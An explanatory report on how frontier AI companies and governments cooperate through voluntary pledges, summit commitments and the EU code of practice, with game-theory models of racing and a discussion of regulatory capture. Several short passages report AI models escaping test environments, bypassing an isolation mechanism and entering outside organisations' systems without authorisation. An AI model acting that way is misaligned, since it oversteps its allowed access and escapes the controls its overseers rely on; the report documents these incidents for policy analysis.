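# Cooperation between frontier AI developers and governments, and what companies' summit pledges achieve

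## What have AI companies promised governments, and in what form?

Voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and report on their systems. Companies have no legal obligation to make these promises and, in most cases, face no legal penalty for breaking them. The practice took its present shape in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced promises from seven American companies. Companies have since made more promises at international summits in Seoul and New Delhi, in agreements with government testers, in their own policy documents and, in September 2026, in an accord that six companies signed with President Trump.

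Governments turned to promises partly because laws take longer. When the White House announced a second round of commitments in September 2023, it called them "an important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. It issued the order that autumn, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2026 accord is less closely tied to law. Its signatories wrote only that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

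### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. Few companies are frontier developers because training these models takes enormous amounts of computing power. The American ones include Google, which makes Gemini; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Microsoft, which trains its own models and was OpenAI's main backer for years. Meta, Amazon and xAI are also in the group. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and reports from December 2026 list it under the name of his rocket company, SpaceX. The best-known frontier developers outside the United States are DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

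The lists of companies that sign pledges do not match this group. The eight that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several of these sell software, chips or data services and have never competed to build the strongest general model. At the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the signatories included Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Sarvam AI, an Indian company that specialises in Indian languages. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts all thirteen signatories as frontier developers, which is a looser use of the term than the one here. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how much of the frontier a pledge covers.

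### Four forms of promise

The simplest form is a pledge to one government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made such pledges at a meeting with Biden in July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Companies that signed in September made eight promises, grouped under safety, security and trust. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. They also promised to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.

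A pledge to one government can be much narrower. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials examine new models before their public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The examinations are done through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models for national security risks.

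Companies also make pledges at the international AI summits that governments have held since 2023. These summits tend to produce two kinds of document, which news reports can easily confuse. States sign a declaration, while companies sign separate commitments, if they sign anything. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the European Union endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but Singh and colleagues put the number of countries at 92.

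The companies' promises are in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are separate from the declaration that about ninety governments backed. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the commitments on 19 February, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Fortune (2026) described them as voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced and the companies endorsed. A company that breaks its commitment has not violated the declaration, and the governments have promised nothing about how OpenAI tests its models.

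A company may also write its own promises in a safety framework, a published policy for managing dangers from its models. Typically, the company names a danger, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it would regard the danger as real, and describes the tests that would show whether a model has reached it. It also says what it will do if a model reaches the threshold, such as strengthen security, filter the model's answers, or delay its release. Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed with their own. A framework is usually far more detailed than anything a company signs with a government, but the company can change it at any time, including the thresholds.

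The last form is a code backed by law, and the main example is the code of practice under the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the European market, with heavier duties for the most capable models. It states these duties in broad terms, and independent experts turned them into the code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the Act. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it some other way, and the Commission can fine either group for failing to meet the duties.

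The European code is an example of co-regulation, in which industry helps write or apply the details of rules that a public authority can enforce. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and polices its own rules, as in the White House accord of September 2026. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord "formalizes industry self-regulation". Trump similarly told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to bring in outside auditors, but auditors hired by a company report to that company, and no public authority has the power to act on what they find.

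Some arrangements fall between these two labels. When CAISI examines a model before release, a public body does the checking, which goes beyond self-regulation, but it does so because the company agreed to hand over the model.

### The instruments in order

The table lists the main instruments by date. It uses Singh and colleagues' counts for the summits. It omits safety frameworks because each company has its own and revises it on its own schedule.

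| Date | Instrument | Who signed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7 companies; 8 more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Pledge to one government |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (UK) | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration by states; countries and companies also agreed that governments would test new models before release |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (South Korea) | 16 companies | Pledge at a summit, next to a separate declaration by states |
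| February 2025 | Paris statement (France) | 57 or 58 countries, without the US and the UK | Declaration by states |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that choose to | Code that law stands behind |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (India) | 13 companies | Pledge at a summit, next to a separate declaration by states |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 companies | Pledge to one government |

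Mostly the same companies sign each time. Of the six that signed the accord in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), all but xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Apple, which the White House announced as the sixteenth signatory of those commitments in July 2024, did not sign the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first seven signatories in 2023, did not sign it either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft had promised CAISI early access to its models only four months earlier, so its decision not to sign does not show that it had stopped cooperating with the government.

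The promises also changed in subject. The early ones dealt mostly with dangerous abilities and security. By the New Delhi summit, the companies were promising to publish statistics on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages, and the states' declaration did not contain the word "safety". Seven months later, the White House accord covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats again, after several signatories disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems or escaped their test environments.

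### Kept, effective, safer

People who argue about whether pledges "work" often mean different things. Some mean that companies did what they said, some that companies did something they would not otherwise have done, and others that the public is better protected as a result. A pledge can succeed in one sense and fail in the others, and judging each requires different evidence.

Whether a company kept its promise is the easiest question to answer, provided that the promise has wording the company could fail to meet, a date, and someone in a position to check. The White House commitments of 2023 vary a great deal on these points. The companies promised to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and any outsider can check whether a report exists. They also promised to invest in protecting their model weights, which only an employee, an auditor or an official with access could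 confirm. Their promise to develop AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", from cancer to climate change, is so broad that any AI company could probably claim to have kept it.

Dates matter just as much, because a company can't be late on a pledge that has no deadline. The 2026 accord had no timeline for the first two months after the companies signed it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that officials of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories in December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, but learning whether the auditors saw anything important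 will take longer and require better access.

It is harder to tell whether a promise changed a company's behaviour, because that depends on what the company would have done without it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the six companies had already put several of the accord's practices in place. A company could keep those parts of the accord without changing anything it does. A promise can also change behaviour even when the company breaks it. For example, a company might promise to publish a safety report on the day it releases a model, then publish it six weeks late, when it might otherwise have published no report at all.

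To measure such an effect, a researcher would want to know how the companies behaved before they signed and how similar companies that did not sign behaved afterwards. Apple joined the 2023 commitments a year after the first group, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the 2026 accord, so a researcher could compare their conduct with that of the signatories over the same months. But the comparison would be weak because companies choose whether to sign, and those that already follow a practice give up the least by promising it. Customers, lawsuits, competitors and new laws also influence both groups, and the samples are tiny, at six, thirteen or sixteen companies. Internal records, such as a memo that gives the pledge as the reason for postponing a launch, would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

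When a promise is narrow, it is easier to judge whether the company would have done the same thing without it. A company has little commercial reason to give government testers an unreleased model, so when one does so under an agreement, the agreement probably influenced the decision.

A company may adopt a new control because of a pledge and run it faithfully, but the control may still fail, so adoption alone does not show that the pledge made AI safer. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An assessor using a checklist would have correctly recorded that OpenAI had this mechanism, even though the model was able to bypass it.

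Incident counts are an unreliable measure of safety because they depend on what companies choose to disclose. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. If a pledge led companies to look harder for such cases and publish more of them, the count would go up even while the systems improved. The gravest harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, are rare or have never happened, so a year without one would be expected with or without the pledge. Better evidence would come from outside testers who attack a company's safeguards before and after it changes them, and from independent investigations of the failures that come to light.

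A pledge could even leave the public worse off if legislators delayed a law because companies had already promised to act responsibly. Other pledges hardly bear on safety in this sense. The thirteen companies in New Delhi promised to publish usage statistics and test their models in more languages. Even if they do both, and would have done neither without the summit, a model that could help someone make a weapon will be as dangerous as before.

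## Why might AI governance need both states and developers?

The argument for joint governance is that governments and developers each lack something only the other can supply, even though legislatures can bind companies without their agreement and companies can set standards among themselves. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) made a prominent version of this argument in *The AI Power Paradox*, published in *Foreign Affairs* a month after the first White House commitments. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist. Mustafa Suleyman was then running Inflection, one of the seven companies that had just signed, so he was arguing for a role that his own company might have filled.

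### What states have and what developers have

A legislature can require every company in its territory to test its models, including companies that would never have volunteered, and courts can fine those that refuse. No company can impose such a requirement on a rival. Voters can also remove a government whose rules they dislike, but they do not elect company boards. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that companies lack this kind of legitimacy, and they would leave states a final veto over policy.

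Developers have the models and the people who built them. Bremmer and Suleyman write that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and that these companies "alone understand (most of) what they are creating". They also see new abilities first. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders repair the software (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). Officials could not have learned of this ability by testing products already on sale.

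The last premise is that AI changes much faster than governments make rules. The EU, for example, took a decade or more to produce its rules on data protection and online platforms. A government could hire its own researchers, and developers could perhaps build a body that polices them credibly, but neither is likely to happen soon. The argument is therefore stronger for joint governance over the next few years than for a permanent arrangement.

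The shortage of public inspectors is much older than AI. Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, wrote about it in mines, nursing homes and drug factories in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They cite an estimate that American officials monitored only 1 or 2 per cent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A company may be better at finding its own problems, but Ayres and Braithwaite warn that companies are not necessarily more willing to fix them.

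Ayres and Braithwaite propose responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher sanctions if the company does not cooperate, and eases off when it does. The harshest sanction might be withdrawing the company's licence. They favour a gentle start because companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite saw nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and managers like these resent inspectors who treat them as cheats. But companies that care only about money will exploit a regulator that can only persuade. On this account, a voluntary pledge is a sensible first step if the company expects a sanction for breaking it. The White House commitments of 2023 set out no such sanction, only the prospect of later legislation.

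### An illustrative example: test or rush

Suppose two developers are about to release competing models, and each can either test its model thoroughly or rush it out. The table gives invented payoffs in arbitrary units of profit, with developer A's first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, care only about profit, and each chooses whether to test or rush. If B tests, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by testing. If B rushes, A earns 3 by rushing and 1 by testing. A earns 2 more by rushing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both will therefore rush and earn 3 each, although both would prefer the outcome in which they both test and earn 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not change these profits, so the developers would make the promise and then break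 it.

Now suppose that the state fines any developer it catches rushing. If the fine is F and the chance of detection is p, a developer that rushes loses pF on average. Testing becomes the better choice when 8 − pF is less than 6 and 3 − pF is less than 1. Both conditions reduce to pF > 2. With a fine of 12, the results are as follows.

| Chance of detection (p) | Expected fine (pF) | A rushes, B tests (A would get 6 by testing) | A rushes, B rushes (A would get 1 by testing) | A's better choice |
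|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | Rush |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 1.8 | Rush |
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Test |

The turning point is a detection chance of one in six. Only the state can impose the fine, F, on a company that has not agreed to pay it. But the chance of detection, p, depends on how much officials know about the testing, and companies hold most of that information.

Without the information, the state would need a much larger fine. With a detection chance of 0.1, the fine would have to exceed 20, two and a half times the most a developer can earn in the example. A company might be unable to pay that, and a court might be unwilling to order it. Requiring more thorough tests could reduce compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that a stricter standard improves the performance of companies that comply but leads more companies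 to risk the penalty. An expected fine of 3 deters rushing when the gain from it is 2, but would no longer deter anyone if stricter tests raised that gain to 4.

Published models of AI races use similar mechanisms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers risk exposure in each round and earn nothing in rounds when they are exposed. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds that punishment can slow unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation, and that rewarding safe conduct sometimes avoids this problem.

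Whether a fine is needed depends on the payoffs. If a developer that rushed alone earned 5 instead of 8, it would do better to test whenever it expected its rival to test. Two developers that trusted each other could then both test without a fine. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, identifies five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, and another is that a company gains little by exploiting its rivals' restraint. In the original example, trust achieves nothing because a developer does better by rushing even if its rival is certain to test.

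With other payoffs there may be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome only when the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13 per cent. The advantage of being first may also be small. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies sometimes release a product too early, but sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

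Companies might also slow down without government involvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company gets ahead of the safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when this risk is low and restrain themselves when it is high, while either outcome is possible at levels in between.

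The model counts only the companies' own lost profits, which I think matters a good deal for the case for state involvement.

The two companies would have little reason to slow down if a disaster would mostly harm other people, and a fine would make the most difference in that case. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

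### Why a company would withhold what it knows

The fine complicates the argument because it gives a developer that is rushing a reason to withhold the information the state needs to raise p, the chance of detection. If the developer's disclosures raised its own chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.25, its expected fine would rise from 1.2 to 3.

Voluntary disclosure runs into the same dilemma as voluntary testing. Suppose that A opens its records, which raises its chance of detection to 0.25, while B's stays at 0.1. A will test and earn 1, while B will rush and earn 6.8 after its expected fine. If both had kept their records closed and rushed, each would have earned 1.8. A is therefore worse off for being open, although each would earn 6 if both opened their records.

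Offering a smaller fine to developers that confess does not solve this. A developer that rushed would confess only if the reduced fine were below the 1.2 it already expects to pay, and 1.2 is too little to deter rushing.

A duty to file routine documents is more promising, because officials can easily notice a missing test report even if they would struggle to detect a rushed test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, without such duties, developers have an incentive to suppress records of danger. A company could still file a false report, so the state would also need inspections or whistleblowers. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest requiring a company's compliance director to tell the regulator whenever managers overrule the compliance staff, with criminal liability for failing to do so.

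Companies have reasons besides fines to stay silent. Ding models a laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous ability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but a rival can infer from it that the laboratory has made progress, and may speed up in response. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but under some conditions it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one.

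A confidential reporting channel can reduce how often a public warning sets off a race, which gives companies one reason to talk privately to a government testing institute. Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for speaking is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even after its rival reacts.

### Should companies have a seat at the table?

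Bremmer and Suleyman argue that, besides providing information, AI companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. They think rules that exclude the companies controlling the technology will fail. They also expect that involving companies early will reduce the need for costly and hostile regulation later.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, has the opposite worry. Her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) is about companies taking over work that democratic governments used to do. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Resisting the Tech Coup*, she described the coup as a "power grab", or an erosion of democratic governments' power relative to tech companies. C4DT's *Book Review* summarises her concern that governments have outsourced important functions, including in national security, to companies that avoid scrutiny by claiming intellectual property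 rights. She also objects to the companies' large role in diplomacy, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup*. From this point of view, a company that signs an agreement alongside states gains a standing that voters did not give it.

Bremmer and Suleyman reserve a veto for states, but this addresses only part of the problem, because a government that depends on a company to explain a model will have trouble judging when to use its veto. Companies can still take part without the status of states. They can give evidence or comment on a draft while governments alone decide, or they can sign their own document, as they did in New Delhi.

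Bremmer has since turned to a different danger, the "frightening fusion of tech power and state power" named in the subtitle of his follow-up essay (introduced in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*). If companies and governments come to share the same interests, a state veto will offer the public little protection.

### Regulatory capture

Relying on companies' expertise also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes unsuccessful lobbying and bad laws that industry did not influence.

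In his classic 1971 theory, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies welcome strict rules because such rules keep new competitors out. Critics raised this concern in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI and the heads of other leading companies supported him. Later theorists added the opposite case, in which an industry obtains weak rules or none.

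Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, which suggest that industry influence leads mostly to weak rules. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one expert thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs billions of dollars. Fifteen of the 17 identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, where companies shape what problems officials discuss and what solutions they consider. Nine mentioned information management, such as withholding facts about a model or publicising only its good uses. This is a direct problem for joint governance because a government that relies on developers for information sees only what they choose to share.

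Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Interviews like these can show which channels experts worry about, but not how far industry influence changed any particular policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and see a significant threat to the rule of law. They also define capture more broadly. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, their definition covers violations and disputed interpretations of copyright, privacy and labour law, although a company can break copyright law without influencing the people who write it.

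Excluding industry altogether would deprive regulators of expertise they need, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. But Ayres and Braithwaite found that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage regulatory capture. A study of 96 Australian agencies showed that regulators were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in that industry. Repeated contact builds trust, but it also gives both sides time to work out a cosy or corrupt deal. Frontier AI has few companies and a small pool of experts, so it closely matches these conditions.

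Governments often try to stop companies from capturing regulators by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, but both measures also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which brings a public interest group into the process. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join the negotiations, and have the right to sue if the regulator failed to act. Because companies could capture the group as well, other groups should be able to compete for its place. A trade union or consumer organisation could play this part in AI governance, but full access would be risky because some test results could help a reader make a weapon or break into a computer system. A government could not share those results with every group that wanted the role.

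### Could states build their own expertise?

A government with its own specialists would depend less on what companies tell it, because the specialists could recognise a misleading test and ask better questions. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments develop this expertise, and government testing institutes already provide some of it. But even the best specialists cannot examine an unreleased model without access to it.

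A state could also train a frontier model itself. That would take years and a lot of money, and it would teach officials more about their own model than about anyone else's. Still, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that a cautious public competitor can improve the outcome of a race in some circumstances.

Even a well-staffed agency that knows exactly what a model can do might give in to pressure from interest groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator partly because AI threatens many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, which could press the regulator to block useful products that compete with them.

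### Information without consent

A government can rely on a company's information without needing its consent to the rules. Tax authorities rely on taxpayers' records, but they do not ask each taxpayer to approve the tax rate. The EU's AI Act likewise binds Meta, which did not sign the code of practice. If developers understand their models best, that is a good reason to give regulators access to those models, which Bremmer and Suleyman also want. It is not by itself a reason for developers to sign international agreements or help decide the rules.

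A developer's consent matters more where a government lacks legal power. India can regulate what an American company sells in India, but it has little means of forcing that company to open its laboratories in California. Even a government with jurisdiction may have no suitable law yet. In that case, a voluntary agreement is the quickest way to get information.

Willing companies may also provide better information than reluctant ones. An American drug company executive told Braithwaite that staff were instructed to answer government inspectors' questions and volunteer nothing else. If an AI company's staff did the same, an inspector could easily miss an ability in a model that nobody outside the company had thought to ask about. Legal powers would give the inspector access to the company, but the inspector would still need staff to mention unexpected results.

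## How do companies shape the commitments made at summits?

A summit's host government chooses the subject and the guests, but it cannot make a foreign company sign anything. It needs wording that the company will accept, so a company can influence a document it did not write. That influence is hard to measure because hosts and companies negotiate in private and the published texts do not list their drafters. Most of the evidence comes from the final wording, the lists of signatories and what the companies were already doing when they signed.

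### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited the leading American developers and several competitors from other countries, including Mistral, Alibaba and Tencent. It had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did so the week before the summit.

Only states signed the Bletchley Declaration. Companies agreed separately that governments would test their next models before release, partly through state-backed safety institutes, as Singh and colleagues describe. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China signed the declaration but did not join the testing agreement.

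The companies voluntarily gave governments a role in testing models, but the agreement did not set a level of danger at which a company would have to hold a model back, or give governments any power over a company that released one anyway. The clearest result was that Britain, the United States, Singapore and others set up institutes to do this testing.

### Seoul, 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies that attended, alongside representatives of 20 governments, the United Nations, academic institutes and civil society groups.

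On the first day, the two host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. The sixteen original signatories were:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States
- Cohere from Canada and Mistral from France
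- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates
- Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea
- Zhipu from China

Apple, Nvidia, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 in all.

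The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, but not all of them met that deadline. Each company has to describe its tests and safeguards and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and make them clear enough for someone to tell whether a model has crossed them. A company may keep developing and releasing a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

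This is the strongest promise in any summit text, but its force depends on decisions the company makes itself. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model can do this. The company adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, repeats the tests and concludes that a novice would now learn very little. It can then release the model and keep its promise. If testers kept getting around the filter and the company had no other remedy, it would have to stop. But the company chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether the filter was good enough. Another company could reach the opposite decision about an identical model without either company breaking its promise.

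Outsiders have a limited role in these decisions. Companies should set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how outsiders help assess the risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that none do. They can withhold commercially sensitive information from the public if the benefit of publishing it is too small to justify the disclosure, but they should still share more detail with trusted actors. They can also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

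Governments could have limited companies' freedom to set their own thresholds. In the same week, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government. Because the companies had promised to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, shared thresholds would have given outsiders a common standard. The declarations at the next two summits did not include any shared thresholds.

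### Paris, 2025

France broadened the agenda in February 2025 to include sustainability, the public interest and access to computing infrastructure. The United States and Britain refused to sign the states' declaration. According to Singh and colleagues, Britain objected that the statement was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, wanted more discussion of AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

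The heads of several leading developers attended the Paris summit, but the companies made no new joint promise on safety. The safety frameworks were due by the summit, which could have made it the natural place to compare them. The summit instead emphasized opportunity, which disappointed some civil society groups, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI in France.

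Macron later returned to safety with his Paris Call for AI Safety, which is separate from the 2025 summit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in November 2026. They promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked effective enforcement.

### New Delhi, 2026

India's IT minister announced the New Delhi commitments at a short ceremony, then called twelve company leaders to the stage by first name, starting with "Sundar, Sam, Dario", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined them.

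Singh and colleagues count thirteen companies as signatories, while The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven, none of them Chinese. Seven of the eleven are foreign: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* quotes much of the pledge, in which the companies promised to publish their usage statistics by the next AI summit. They will remove identifying details, combine the data across many users and sort it into categories. A company might report what share of its users' conversations in India concern programming or schoolwork. The statistics are meant to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. Companies can publish the figures themselves or contribute them to an international project.

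The companies also promised to test how well their systems work in a "subset" of languages and cultural contexts. They kept the freedom to choose which systems to test and which tools and benchmarks (standard tests) to use. They said they would work with local groups on tests for under-represented languages.

This promise addresses a real weakness. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, write that models work unevenly across the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating English tests is not enough, because they could still miss what local users ask about. For example, a health test written for Western users might contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the promise but worry that companies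 will treat it as a formality.

DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes the promise as extending safety testing to more languages. But the wording in the Millennium Post covers capabilities and performance, so a company could comply without testing whether its safeguards work in Hindi or Tamil. Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) notes that the commitments did not openly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on AI risks.

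### The texts compared

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the two New Delhi promises. It leaves out Bletchley because the testing agreement there was made jointly with governments, and Paris because companies made no joint safety pledge there.

| | Seoul: severe risks | New Delhi: usage data | New Delhi: languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "Will" assess risks; "commit not to" develop or deploy in the extreme case | "Will publish" statistics; "will work to" improve analysis | "Will evaluate" a subset of languages; "aspire to" improve performance |
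| Threshold | Each company sets its own | None | No minimum score or number of languages |
| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Statistics due by the next summit, June 2027 | None |
| Verifier | None named | None named | None named |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Seoul pledge is the most demanding of the three, since a company that kept it might have to abandon a product. The pledge to publish usage statistics is much less demanding, but the easiest for an outsider to check.

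The Asia Group expects the New Delhi signatories to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed at the request of the G7. AI organisations describe their own practices under the framework, so using it would give the public more information but not an independent check. A Brookings analysis found that the format makes the reports hard to compare, and recommended stronger verification of their contents.

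### Setting the agenda

In May 2023, the month before he announced the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The same three executives signed a public statement that month comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. The summit's main subject was catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. This timing suggests that the companies helped put that subject on the agenda, but many independent scientists also signed the statement, and they could have persuaded Sunak instead.

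In New Delhi, company leaders had similar access but discussed different subjects. Modi chaired a round table of chief executives, and the talks between company and Indian leaders covered investment, joint research and supply chains, according to The Asia Group. Perrigo reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in his speech that advanced AI could lead to a global totalitarian regime, but the commitments OpenAI endorsed did not address this danger. There is no public sign that the company asked for stronger ones.

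### Drafting and existing practice

The Seoul text includes a paragraph of current "best practices" that covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments of 2023, in largely the same words. Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories had already made those commitments, seven in the first White House group and two, Cohere and IBM, in September 2023.

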